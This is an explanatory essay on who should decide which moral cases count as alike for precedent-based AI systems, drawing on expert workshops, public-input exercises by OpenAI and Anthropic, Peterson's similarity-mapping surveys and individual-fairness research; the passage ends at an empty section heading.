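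Surveys can also show that, for some types of case, the choice of premise makes no difference because every candidate population gives the same answer. They can lead people to reconsider their own verdicts, such as those that soften with distance. The philosopher John Rawls described moral thinking as adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. If he was right, survey answers are a kind of moral evidence, though further reflection may overturn them.

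### Fair principles or true ones

According to one influential argument about AI, developers should look for principles that people who disagree can accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. Every major theory has implications that most people find wrong in some cases, so nobody can build one into a machine with much confidence. Even someone who had found the true theory couldn't convince everyone else with evidence and argument, because reasonable people disagree about what is valuable. Building the theory in anyway would impose one group's values on everyone else, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination.

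For the bag case, this means asking how the two groups could fairly choose a weight for intent without first establishing which weight is correct. One could look for values that different moral traditions already share, such as basic human rights. One could ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own position or moral beliefs. Or people could discuss the question and vote.

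Of these procedures, only voting reliably produces numerical weights. Someone behind the veil doesn't know whether he will be the man who took the bag or the owner who lost the medicine, so he would probably want both intent and harm to count, but it is hard to see how he would arrive at 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other. Human rights rule out some similarity measures but allow a great many others.

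The opposing view is that some similarity judgments are mistaken, and that fairness to the people who hold them is irrelevant. A group might, for example, give no weight to a victim's suffering if the victim is a foreigner. Its measure of similarity would rate beating a foreign worker as very close to scolding him, because it ignores the main difference between the two acts, which is how much he suffers. Most people would not want a compromise between this measure and their own. Evidence might correct the group if it believes that foreigners feel less pain, but it won't help if the group's members know about the pain and don't care.

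Defenders of fair procedures can answer that their approach starts by assuming that people are free and equal, which already rules out a measure on which some victims count for nothing. This is a good answer, but the group that uses such a measure rejects the assumption, so the procedure still imposes a value on it. Any fair procedure seems to need a few non-negotiable moral claims. The two groups in the bag case don't test those claims, since both give some weight to intent and to harm. For disagreements like theirs, a fair procedure is probably the most a developer can hope for.

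### Experts

Experts can claim authority because they know things that other people don't. A doctor knows that missing a dose of one medicine is harmless and that missing a dose of another can kill, so she can see an important difference between two mistakes that look the same to people without medical training.

With funding from OpenAI, Feng and colleagues designed case repositories that give experts this kind of role. They began with 33 "seed" cases, legal questions that someone might put to a chatbot, many from an advice forum on Reddit. In August 2023 they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, three or four at a time. The experts considered five kinds of response, including a refusal, a general answer and a detailed answer that cites particular laws, and explained which features of a case made each one appropriate.

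In one seed case, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users asks what its legal strategy should be. The experts' "key dimensions" included where the company operates, whether minors play its games, what kind of data it collects and what its advertisers do with data. GPT-4, a language model, then rewrote the case, changing one dimension at a time. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in a third they share it with the company.

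At the next stage, members of the public each read a case and rate all five responses on three five-point scales: how appropriate the response is, how likely it is to harm the rater, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question.

By the time the public chooses among responses, the experts have largely fixed which differences between cases can count as relevant. Suppose many people think that a chatbot should give fuller legal advice to someone who can't afford a lawyer. If no expert mentioned money, GPT-4 won't produce two cases that differ only in what the person can afford. The ratings then won't show that people hold this view, and nobody asks the public which cases are alike.

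The public has some say over the experts' list, because a second task lets people change the dimension or edit a case directly. Other people then judge the revised version. But Feng and colleagues included this task partly to catch nonsensical details, and people who start from a case shaped by experts may not think of features nobody has mentioned. A simple improvement would be to let the public add dimensions before GPT-4 writes the variations.

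The main problem with relying on experts is that knowing the law doesn't make someone an authority on how much each feature should matter morally. Experts may also share a background or an interest. All 20 workshop participants came from the United States or Britain, and Feng and colleagues want future workshops to include people who know non-Western legal systems. Some participants worried that AI would automate skilled work, which could give a lawyer a reason to prefer responses that send people to a lawyer.

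One could argue that experts should only identify the features that change what is likely to happen, and let others decide how much each one should count. This division of labour is sensible but imperfect, because whether to list someone's race or income as a feature is partly a moral question, however well the experts understand its effects.

Caputo, who has since begun working with the project's researchers, argues that its reliance on experts undermines the pluralism that cases would otherwise allow. He proposes that the public choose principles, such as fairness, and that a language model generate many possible applications of each. People would then judge whether each application fits the principle.

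But the language model would then determine how the cases vary. Caputo himself describes such models as majoritarian because they tend to reproduce the most common view in their training data. His proposal could therefore replace 20 lawyers, who explained their choices, with a model whose criteria for relevance are much harder to examine. The proposal would still be an improvement in one respect, because people could object to particular examples and say why.

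### People with a stake

On the University of Washington website for the case repositories, the researchers argue for giving the public a role because people often accept a decision they disagree with if they see the process as legitimate and know that it represented their opinions. They therefore want the people an AI tool affects to help decide its precedents. For a public chatbot, that would be a representative sample of the general public, and for a private tool, a particular community. The public ratings were still at the pilot stage when the researchers described this plan.

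A system often affects people who don't use it. In another of the seed cases, a tenant let someone stay in an apartment as a favour. The guest now refuses to leave, owes the tenant money, and hit the tenant when asked for it. The guest's daughter is living there too. The tenant consults the chatbot, but the guest and his daughter could lose their home because of its advice.

Affected people have a strong claim because mistakes harm them, and they may understand that harm better than anyone else. But they may be biased. In the bag case, the owner of the medicine would presumably stress the harm, and the man who took it would stress his innocent intentions. People can also be biased against their own interests. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have little opportunity or hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation, so they may not recognise a wrong done to them as serious.

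Courts deal with bias by letting both sides argue and having someone else decide. A developer could similarly recruit people who have been on each side of such disputes, and ask whether the list of features leaves out anything that mattered to them. Bias should also be less of a problem when people judge similarity before they know which side of a future case they will be on. Deciding who counts as affected is harder. Whether the daughter counts depends on whether her interests are relevant, which is the kind of question the affected people were supposed to answer.

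Users can appeal to consent, since they chose the system and can usually stop using it. This is a good reason to follow a user's own sense of similarity when the consequences fall only on that user, but a poor one when they fall on the guest and his daughter, who agreed to nothing.

Consent may not mean much for users either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drew its early list of principles partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Caputo remarks, perhaps not entirely seriously, that Apple's terms might be more representative because more than two billion people have agreed to them. Hardly anyone would conclude that those terms express humanity's values. Consent would mean more if users could see which precedents a system treated as similar and change the weights, within limits that protect other people.

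### The public and local communities

The general public's claim rests on equality. If a system will shape everyone's life, it seems fair that everyone should have an equal say in how it works. A vote can also give a decision legitimacy that correctness alone wouldn't, because people have endorsed the rules they live under.

Majorities can ignore minorities, though, and Anthropic's 2023 experiment gives a small example. The company asked about 1,000 people to propose and vote on principles for an AI system on the online platform Polis, then reduced the results to a "collective constitution" of 75 principles. According to Caputo, it overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the collective constitution performed as well on various benchmarks as one trained on Anthropic's, and was less biased.

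But the participants fell into two groups that disagreed strongly on some points, such as whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Where they disagreed, only the majority's principles were included. The resulting model would apply those principles to everyone, including people who had voted against them.

Caputo's answer comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that judges should mostly respect majority opinion but give it much less weight when basic rights are at stake. Caputo suggests giving AI systems higher-order principles of this kind. A majority might then be free to set how much weight a similarity measure gives to intent, but not to decide that an assault matters less because of the victim's religion. This limit seems sensible, although someone has to decide which matters are protected, and the majority can't decide that alone.

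People in different countries weigh the same features differently, so a developer who wants to follow "the public" also has to say which public. A local community has a claim because its members have to live with one another and know what an act means there. Enga village courts, for example, disregard intent in accidents to keep the peace.

Communities can also oppress some of their own members, and the people who speak for a community may be the ones who benefit. Basic rights that apply everywhere would help with this too, and so would asking a cross-section of members instead of only the leaders. These measures wouldn't help much when a case involves more than one community. If the man who took the bag and its owner come from different communities, neither community has an obvious right to decide how much weight each similarity gets.

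### Idealised judges

All of these groups contain people who are misinformed, biased or in a hurry. A developer could instead try to follow the judgments people would make if they knew all the facts, had no personal interest in the outcome and had thought about it for a long time. Philosophers sometimes call someone in this position an ideal observer. The idea helps explain what is wrong with the group that thinks foreigners feel less pain, since its members would change their judgment if they were better informed.

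However, nobody can consult ideal observers, so someone has to guess what they would think, and that person then has the real authority. Ideal observers also might not all agree. David Hume argued that a person can have all the facts, reason perfectly and still want something harmful. Two fully informed people could likewise disagree about whether intent matters more than harm.

Idealisation is more useful for checking the judgments of real people. A developer could give raters the relevant facts, show them the best arguments against their judgments and ask them again a week later. Judgments that changed would count for less. The developer would still have influence, because someone has to select the facts and arguments, but outsiders could inspect the selection.

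### Two lessons from law

In common-law countries, judges decide which precedents a new case resembles, and many of them are unelected. People tolerate this partly because judges must give reasons and others can correct them. A later court can distinguish the decision, and a legislature can usually override it with a new law. Caputo argues that case-based AI needs similar oversight, and that the features used to compare cases should be open to public deliberation if the results will govern people.

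If he is right, who can challenge a similarity measure may matter more than who writes the first version. Experts could draft one, as long as other people could see it and force changes. The comparison with courts is weak in one respect, because a court's ruling is public and the losing side has a strong reason to read it, while a chatbot may make a great many similarity judgments that only one user sees.

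Caputo also borrows from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who pointed out that people can often agree on the outcome of a case without agreeing on the reasons. Sunstein called these agreements "incompletely theorized" and thought they helped people with different values live together. They make it easier to agree on precedents but, as in the bag case, don't settle which new cases those precedents cover.

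The other lesson concerns the facts. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled eight to one for a police officer who had ended a high-speed chase by ramming the fleeing driver's car, which left the driver paralysed. The majority thought a video of the chase showed the danger to the public so clearly that no reasonable jury could see it differently, and the Court put the video on its website.

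For *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), Kahan, Hoffman and Braman showed the video to 1,350 Americans. A majority agreed with the Court, but Black and white viewers, richer and poorer viewers, and liberals and conservatives differed significantly over how much danger the driver had posed and whether the police needed to use deadly force. The researchers thought the result of the case might be defensible, but they objected to the claim that only one view was reasonable, because it dismissed the perceptions of identifiable groups of citizens.

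A similarity measure takes the features of each case as given. In the bag case, the system recorded intent as 0 and harm as 1. If the feature were "posed a deadly risk", people who watched the same video would record different values, and the measure would retrieve different precedents even if everyone agreed about the weights. Who describes the cases can therefore matter as much as who compares them.

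The study also bears on the idea that some similarity judgments are mistaken. Some factual disagreements do have a right answer, and the majority may well have judged the danger correctly. But a developer who wants to discard a judgment as unreasonable should first check who holds it. If the dissenters mostly belong to one social group, they may have experience that the others lack, and discarding their answers would remove that group's view from the system.

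### Who decides now

In practice, developers decide which similarities matter. Their claim rests mainly on accountability, because a company knows how its system works, has to choose some behaviour for it, and can face lawsuits or lose customers if things go wrong. But it has a commercial interest in the answer, and the public didn't elect it. Companies can reply that they publish their rules and ask for comments, so outsiders can criticise those rules. This is a real safeguard, though critics can't compel a company to change anything.

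OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants from its models in a public document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that any employee can propose changes and that a broad group from different departments approves the final version. Users and developers who build on the models can override many of the defaults, but not the hard rules. The latest version, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the document around five values.

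Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values, care, includes following "relevant social and professional norms". Someone still has to decide which norms are relevant, and to whom.

The Spec also contains short examples of good and bad responses, many of them to hard prompts near a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. These work somewhat like precedents, and OpenAI compares the document's role with that of a constitution and case law. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, with several considerations all supporting the same one. If so, readers can learn as little from them about the weight OpenAI gives each consideration as they could from the two precedents in the bag case about intent and harm.

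OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (27 August 2025) describes how the company sought public input from about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then compared these rankings with those of a model it had told to apply the Spec.

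People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure is hard to interpret, partly because guessing would give 50% if it refers to pairs of responses. OpenAI also notes that the model's earlier training involved data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.

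OpenAI staff then decided which changes to adopt, which to postpone and which to reject on grounds of principle or feasibility. They were cautious partly because participants had judged individual responses without considering wider effects, such as what permissive rules on sexual content might mean for children's safety. That concern is legitimate, and it amounts to asking what participants would have said if they had been better informed. But OpenAI answered that question itself, and it acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

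Anthropic's arrangement is similar. The company published a new constitution for its models on 22 January 2026, and says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the document directly shapes how Claude behaves. *Claude's Constitution* calls itself the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, and credits many people inside and outside the company, along with several Claude models. Shortly after the 2023 experiment with public input, Claude was still using Anthropic's own constitution, according to a news report that Caputo cites.

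The company has since heard from far more people on a different subject. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a study, published on 18 March 2026, in which nearly 81,000 Claude.ai users explained how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. The sample is large, but people who use Claude may well differ from those who don't, including people affected by users' conversations.

Participants in these exercises proposed principles, ranked responses or described their hopes and fears, but none of the exercises asked them which cases were alike. OpenAI has released its data, however, and the written explanations may mention some of the features that people thought relevant. Researchers could use these explanations to compile a list of features that didn't come only from experts, although OpenAI's choice of prompts would still limit the list.

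## Asking people how similar two cases are

The most direct way to find out which cases people consider alike is to show them two cases at a time and ask. The philosopher Martin Peterson bases a method for resolving moral questions on such answers. In *Moralens geometri* (Swedish for "the geometry of morality"), Peterson (2017) explains the method using ratings from 583 of his students at Texas A&M University.

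### From ratings to a map

The method has six steps.

1. The researcher writes short descriptions of a set of cases. Peterson used ten about technology, such as whether China may censor the internet.
2. Raters say how alike the cases in each pair are from a moral point of view. Ten cases make 45 pairs.
3. The researcher averages the answers for each pair and enters them in a similarity matrix. In Peterson's table, 0 means that two cases are fully alike and 7 that they have no moral similarities at all, so his numbers are distances.
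4. A computer program turns the table into a map, on which cases lie close together if raters consider them alike.
5. The researcher marks the *prototypes*, which are especially clear examples of a moral principle.
6. The researcher divides the map into regions, each made up of all the points that are nearer to one prototype than to any other. Mathematicians call this a Voronoi tessellation. A new case falls under the principle whose region it lands in.

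The program that draws the map uses *multidimensional scaling*. Peterson compares it to measuring the distances between ten remote cities along the earth's curved surface, then using them to draw a flat map. Some distances on the map will be slightly wrong, and the program looks for the arrangement with the least error. An exact map of ten cases could need nine dimensions, so researchers usually accept an approximate one in two or three.

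Some ratings don't fit on a map however many dimensions it has. In Peterson's table, case 5 is 0.9 from case 7 and 2.5 from case 8, so on a map cases 7 and 8 could be at most 3.4 apart, but the students' average was 4.4. Different students rated each pair, so chance may explain part of the gap, but people may also think that case 5 resembles case 7 in one respect and case 8 in another. Adding 1 to every distance would be just enough to make these three cases fit, and some versions of the technique allow this kind of adjustment.

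Peterson describes two ways of placing the prototypes. The researcher can choose them in advance, for example by picking cases on which raters are nearly unanimous. When he asked which principle should decide whether it was wrong to launch the space shuttle Challenger after warnings about leaks, 89.5% of the students picked the precautionary principle, which calls for reasonable measures against serious but uncertain threats. The researcher can also put each principle's prototype at the centre of all the cases to which most raters applied that principle. When Peterson did this, all but two cases landed in the region of the principle that most students had chosen for them. The two exceptions were precautionary cases that ended up under sustainability and fairness.

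The map assigns each case a principle, but someone still has to decide how the principle applies, such as whether the precautions taken before a launch were reasonable. The method is therefore less automatic than it looks, which matters because Peterson has proposed using it to align autonomous machines with human values. He thinks it has an advantage over methods that require programmers to write a utility function (a formula that scores every outcome) in advance. Shea (2019), reviewing Peterson's book *The Ethics of Technology*, doubted that the principles were ready for a machine to apply. Shea found that when the book turned to actual cases, the weighing of competing considerations returned in other forms, including disagreements about which prototype was most similar.

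### Similar in what respect?

Shrader-Frechette's review, also titled *The Ethics of Technology* (2017), made a more basic objection. It applied Goodman's criticism to Peterson's question, which doesn't say in what respect the cases should be similar. One person might compare two cases by how catastrophic the consequences could be, and another by how fair they are, so averaging their answers would combine numbers that measure different things. Lokhorst (2018), in *Martin Peterson*, repeated the objection and listed more than a hundred virtues, from acceptance to zeal, that a rater might have in mind.

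Peterson deliberately didn't tell people in what respect to compare the cases. He doubted that they could accurately compare cases along dimensions a researcher had chosen beforehand, and preferred to interpret the dimensions once the map was finished. Shrader-Frechette replied that if people can't compare cases in a named respect, there is little reason to trust their comparisons when no respect is named. Interpreting the map afterwards also leaves a lot to the researcher's judgment. Peterson interpreted the dimensions of his maps as roughly freedom, uncertainty and time, which Shea found plausible but thinly argued.

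Telling raters in which respect to compare the cases also has a drawback, because they can no longer respond to features the researcher never considered. Whether the answers are worth averaging depends partly on how much raters have in common, and a survey can provide some evidence of this.

### The test in Texas

Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, set out to answer these critics with new data. They prepared ten engineering-ethics cases of about 100 to 200 words, two for each of five principles: cost-benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. They tried to avoid superficial similarities between the two cases for each principle. For example, one autonomy case was about internet censorship in China, and the other was about a Texas law that stopped the city of Denton from banning fracking.

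Each student answered the question "How similar are the following cases from a moral point of view?" for all 45 pairs, on a seven-point scale from "very dissimilar" to "very similar". The instructions told students to ignore accidental factual, physical or historical similarities, but did not say what to look for instead. The students also chose which of the five principles, if any, should be applied to each case. They did this before rating similarity in Survey A and afterwards in Survey B.

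All the participants were students in a compulsory engineering ethics course at Texas A&M, and 475 completed one of the surveys. Verheyen and Peterson removed those who failed an attention check, hadn't understood the instructions or admitted to too little effort. That left 173 students in Survey A and 219 in Survey B. The researchers collected no personal details, but about 78% of the students they invited were men.

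On the three-dimensional maps, the two cases for each principle were close together in both surveys. The maps from the two surveys were also similar, so it apparently made little difference whether students had just been thinking about the principles. On the two-dimensional maps, the autonomy and fairness cases were not clearly separated.

A program has a lot of freedom when it places only ten points in three dimensions, so a good fit proves little by itself. Verheyen and Peterson therefore compared the error of their maps, known as *stress*, with the error of maps drawn from random numbers. In three dimensions, stress was .088 in both surveys, just under the cut-off of .092 for passing the test. The average for random numbers was .140. The maps did much better on a second test, which compared them with maps made by shuffling the same ratings among the pairs.

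The students' average ratings had a *reliability* of .99 out of a possible 1 in both surveys, meaning that another sample from the same population would closely reproduce them. *Agreement*, or how closely individual raters' judgments match one another, was much lower. The correlation between two students' ratings averaged only .29 in Survey A and .23 in Survey B.

The students differed over principles too. Only 9% of them matched all ten cases to the principles the researchers had intended. This figure overstates their disagreement, because it leaves out even students who matched nine. On average, students chose the intended principle for about seven cases out of ten, and it was the most popular choice for every case. If each student's choices had been independent from case to case, only about 3% would have matched all ten. Some cases were much less clear than others. For a case about the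 cost of carbon emissions, 46% of the students in Survey A chose the cost-benefit principle and 33% chose sustainability.

To study these differences, Verheyen and Peterson used *individual-differences scaling*, which starts with a map for the whole group and then stretches or shrinks each dimension to fit one person's ratings. This can change the verdict in the bag case. Suppose that the map has intent on one axis and harm on the other, and that the man who took the medicine by mistake is equally far from the deliberate theft and the harmless mistake, on the border between their regions. Stretching the intent axis moves him into the region for the harmless mistake, while stretching the harm axis moves him into the region for the theft.

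No student in the Texas study had a weight near zero on any dimension, which suggests that every student's ratings were at least somewhat related to the group map. But people can give some weight to every dimension and still disagree about a verdict, as the two groups in the bag case do. Students who departed from the intended principles more often tended to fit the group map less well, with correlations between .26 and .35.

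### How a stable average can hide disagreement

Reliability can be high when agreement is low because averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each rater. To see how this works, rescale each student's 45 ratings so that they have a variance of 1, and suppose that any two students' ratings have a correlation of *r*. The sum of *n* students' ratings contains *n* variances of 1 and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*, so the variance of their average is

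(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*² = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

Now take another *n* students from the same population. Each of them has a covariance of *r* with each student in the original sample, so the covariance between the two averages is also *r*. Dividing this by the variance gives the correlation between the averages, which is the reliability:

reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. For the 173 students in Survey A, it gives 50.17 / 50.88, or about .99. The table compares the formula's results with the figures that Verheyen and Peterson report, including their averages for many small random samples.

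| Survey | Students | Correlation between two students | Reliability from the formula | Reported reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all students | 173 | .29 | .99 | .99 |
| B, all students | 219 | .23 | .98 | .99 |
| A, small samples | 17 | .29 | .87 | .88 |
| B, small samples | 22 | .23 | .87 | .86 |

The reliability of .99 is therefore due in large part to the number of students. Even if the correlation between two students had been only .05, a sample of 173 would have had a reliability of .90.

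Under the same assumptions, a typical student's ratings correlate at about √*r* with the average of a very large group, which is .54 for Survey A and .48 for Survey B. So the average accounts for less than a third of the variation in a typical student's ratings. The rest could come from real moral differences or from careless answers. The researchers asked about each pair only once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

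Shrader-Frechette's example is also compatible with these figures. Suppose half the students compare cases only by fairness, and the other half only by the risk of catastrophe. Two students' judgments have a correlation of .58 if they come from the same half, and zero otherwise. About half of all pairs come from the same half, so the average correlation is again about .29 and the reliability about .99, but the averaged judgments describe neither half's view. Such a clean split seems unlikely given the results of the individual-differences scaling, but an average could easily hide a milder one.

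Verheyen and Peterson showed that different people's ratings were related, since the averages would have had no stable structure if the answers had been random or entirely personal. This doesn't establish that the students share one view of which cases are alike.

High reliability helps a developer predict how more students like these would answer, but not how another population would. One of the ten cases is about Boca Chica, a Texas village whose residents face evacuation during rocket launches and may get no compensation. Their average judgments might be just as stable but place different cases close together.

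Peterson's earlier research hints that it matters which people are asked. According to Shea, only 41% of the professional philosophers in one study applied the sustainability principle to a climate case that Peterson considered a prototype for it. Peterson suggested that this was partly because many of them were American and Americans tend to be sceptical about climate change. Shea found this unlikely, but if Peterson is right, the prototypes themselves may depend on which country's philosophers a researcher asks.

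### How many raters and prototypes a map needs

A map can be unstable even when the ratings used to make it are fairly reliable. Verheyen and Peterson drew 100 random samples of various sizes from each survey and tested the resulting maps against random numbers and shuffled ratings. The table shows how many maps failed at least one test.

| Students in each sample | Survey A, two dimensions | Survey B, two dimensions | Survey A, three dimensions | Survey B, three dimensions |
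|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 30% | 50% | 37% |
| 40 | 19% | 14% | 28% | 9% |
| 80 | 6% | 3% | 14% | 1% |

A developer who wants a separate map for a small community might therefore need around 80 raters from it if they disagree as much as these students did, and perhaps fewer if they agree more.

The structure also mostly disappeared when the researchers kept only one case per principle. Choosing one case from each of the five pairs gives 32 possible sets, and the large majority produced maps no better than those made from shuffled ratings. Verheyen and Peterson conclude that the structure is mostly local, meaning that it comes largely from the similarity of the two cases for each principle. The maps also represented small distances better than large ones.

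This test may be too hard to pass, however. Five cases make only ten pairs, and a three-dimensional map can reproduce almost any ten distances, so real ratings have little chance of fitting better than shuffled ones. Still, if the structure is mostly local, the map would be most useful for a new case that closely resembles a prototype. It would be less reliable for a case that falls between several prototypes, where a developer is more likely to need help.

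### Ratings, triads and piles

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of cases. With *n* cases there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 cases make 190 pairs and 100 cases make 4,950. The Texas students typically took 26 minutes to rate 45 pairs and choose ten principles, or about half a minute per question. At that pace, one person would need about an hour and a half to rate every pair of 20 cases, and about 40 hours for 100 cases.

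Researchers can divide the pairs among raters, as Peterson did in his earlier study, where 30 to 52 students rated each pair. But then nobody fills in a whole matrix, so it is hard to tell which raters think alike. Researchers can also compare new cases only with the prototypes. With ten prototypes, each new case needs ten ratings, however many cases the system has stored. Some learning algorithms can use a similarity matrix directly, without a map, but somebody still has to supply the ratings.

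Researchers can also use a *triad*, in which the rater sees three cases and says which of two is more like the third. In the bag case, the rater would say whether the man is more like the deliberate thief or more like the person who took an empty bag by mistake. Raters don't have to turn their impressions into numbers, and they make the same comparison that a system following the nearest precedent has to make.

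A single triad shows which of two cases is closer to a third, but not by how much. The number of triads also grows faster than the number of pairs. Ten cases make 120 triads, and 20 cases make 1,140. The answers may depend on which alternatives the researcher offers, as they did when Tversky asked people which country was most like Austria.

*Free sorting* is quicker. Raters put the cases into as many piles as they like. For each rater, the researcher scores a pair 1 if the two cases are in the same pile and 0 if they aren't, then averages the scores across raters. Each rater places each case only once, so ten cases take ten decisions instead of 45. But a rater who thinks the man with the bag somewhat resembles both precedents has to pick one pile or give him his own, so the data don't record the partial resemblance.

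Verheyen and Peterson imitated free sorting with the answers they already had. They treated two cases as in the same pile if a student had chosen the same principle for both. The resulting three-dimensional maps closely resembled the ones based on similarity ratings, which suggests that a less demanding question may sometimes give much the same map. But the students chose from a list of principles that the researchers supplied, and they might have made different piles if they had sorted the cases freely.

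### How wording can steer the answers

Small changes in a question can affect the answers, as Norenzayan and colleagues found when they asked either which group a drawing "belongs to" or which group it is "most similar to". The phrase "from a moral point of view" leaves open whether the purpose of the comparison is compensation, punishment or something else. A developer who knows what a system will do should probably state that in the question.

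The instruction to ignore "accidental" similarities has a different problem, because raters must decide what is relevant before they can follow it. If two cases both involve a government overruling local people, for instance, some raters would regard that as a historical detail and others as the main moral issue.

The descriptions of the cases may have an even larger effect. Shrader-Frechette argued that Peterson's descriptions gave so little detail that they largely determined the answers. His description of the greenhouse-gas case included only facts about sustainability, and most respondents chose the sustainability principle. She thought many might have chosen fairness if the description had added that poor countries have produced the least emissions but will suffer the most from them.

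The later study is open to a similar criticism. Its autonomy principle forbids reducing people's "independence, self-governance or freedom". The Denton case describes property owners who felt the law had restricted their independence, self-governance and freedom, and its final question repeats all three words. The case about Chinese censorship also includes a question about limits on users' "freedom". Students could have rated the two cases as similar because they noticed the same moral vocabulary, without working out for themselves what the cases have in common.

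This also weakens the evidence from Survey B, where students rated similarity before they saw the list of principles. The case descriptions already contained some of the ideas in the principles, though Verheyen and Peterson say the students had no previous exposure to them. The students were also taking a course in engineering ethics, and Lokhorst says the five principles resemble a list of fashionable topics that students of the field know well.

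Developers could test for this by having people with different views describe the same case. One description of Denton could stress self-government, and another could stress the money that landowners would lose if the city banned fracking. Large differences in similarity ratings between the descriptions would show that the ratings depended heavily on who wrote the description.

### Whether the judgments are accurate

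Verheyen and Peterson accept that a survey can't show what anyone ought to do without a further premise. Their premise is that people's similarity judgments are, on average, "reasonably accurate", but their study doesn't test it.

An experiment on health care gives some reason for doubt. Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018), in *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, asked 82 people in London, mostly students, which of two groups of patients the National Health Service should treat. The health scale ran from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), and treatment would restore everyone in the chosen group to 1. In one choice, the first group had 48 people at 0.95 and the second had 27 people at 0.91.

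Treating the second group helps the people who are worse off and also does slightly more good in total (27 × 0.09 = 2.43, compared with 48 × 0.05 = 2.40). Standard theories of distributive justice therefore favour it. But of the 79 people in the main analysis, 58% chose the larger group at least two times out of three. One of them explained that this would help 21 more people and that the difference in severity was only 0.04. With that difference, though, each person in the second group would gain almost twice as much.

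When the gains were plainly different, with the alternative being to treat 12 people who would each gain 0.22, only 23% still preferred to treat the 48. Voorhoeve and his co-authors found that about two-fifths of the participants were best described by a simple rule: if two options seem similar in one respect and different in another, ignore the similar respect and choose the option that is better in the other.

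This rule can make choices inconsistent. A majority preferred treating the 48 people to treating the 27, and treating the 27 to treating a third group of 19 people who would each gain 0.13. But a majority also preferred treating the 19 to treating the 48. Similarly, a system that uses precedents might carry a verdict from one case to a second and then to a third because each difference seemed small, even though people would see an important difference between the first case and the third.

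The experiment doesn't show that the Texas students' ratings were inaccurate. It concerned the similarity of two quantities, the size of a health gain and the number of people treated, rather than of whole cases. The researchers also inferred similarity mainly from participants' choices instead of asking for ratings. The display may have contributed to the result, because it showed the number of patients in much larger type than the health scores. However, the researchers point out that participants gave health plenty of weight in other choices.

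The results show that people can treat a morally important difference as negligible. If raters make the same mistake with whole cases, adding more raters would make the average more reliable but wouldn't correct the mistake, because averaging only removes errors that people don't share.

Such a mistake would be harder to detect in ratings of whole cases. Voorhoeve and his co-authors could compare people's choices with theories of justice that all implied the same answer, but there is no comparable standard for how similar a theft is to a cruel rumour. Researchers might still find some of these mistakes by pointing out a difference that raters seem to have overlooked and asking them again.

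## Asking people whether two cases should be treated the same

A developer can ask people whether it would be unfair to treat two cases differently, instead of asking how similar the cases are. This question comes from research on automated decisions about people, such as loan applicants or defendants. It is based on what researchers call *individual fairness*, the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment.

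### A limit on how far outcomes may differ

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the idea a precise form. For each person *x*, a system has a set of probabilities M(*x*), one for each possible outcome. A similarity measure designed for the task gives the distance d(*x*, *y*) between two people, from 0 to 1. The system is fair if, for every pair of people,

D(M(*x*), M(*y*)) ≤ d(*x*, *y*)

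D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. One way to measure it is to add up the absolute differences in the probability of each outcome and halve the total. With only two outcomes, this is the difference in people's chances of getting the better one.

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives an example of a violation. Two college applicants come from the same school and have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The measure ignores wealth and places them 0.01 apart. The system gives the wealthier applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other a 0.7 chance, so D is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, twenty times the limit.

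The condition also applies to the bag case. Suppose the system always condemns the deliberate thief and always excuses the person who took an empty bag. On Group 1's measure, the man who took the medicine by mistake is 0.2 from the excused case, so his chance of condemnation can be at most 0.2. He is 0.8 from the condemned case, so it must also be at least 0.2. His chance must therefore be exactly 0.2 on Group 1's measure, and exactly 0.7 on Group 2's. A system that follows the nearest precedent breaks the condition on both measures, because it either always or never condemns him.

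Few people would want a lottery to decide whether someone is to blame. Fleisher mentions a similar complaint from earlier critics, that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid sharp cutoffs such as a minimum driving age. The condition also doesn't guarantee good outcomes. A college that rejects everyone satisfies it, as Fleisher points out, though capable applicants could rightly complain.

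### Who supplies the measure

The framework depends on its measure of how similar people are for the task, and Dwork and colleagues called justifying this measure one of the most challenging parts of their work. Ideally it would capture the truth about who is similar, or failing that, the best approximation society could agree on. They expected a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose it, because they didn't trust the company making the decisions. They wanted it to be public and open to continual revision.

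They also considered asking a panel of experts for distances, or letting users of an online service choose from a menu of measures, each of which protects certain attributes. They left open whether it makes sense to apply different measures to different users.

### Learning distances from a fair-minded judge

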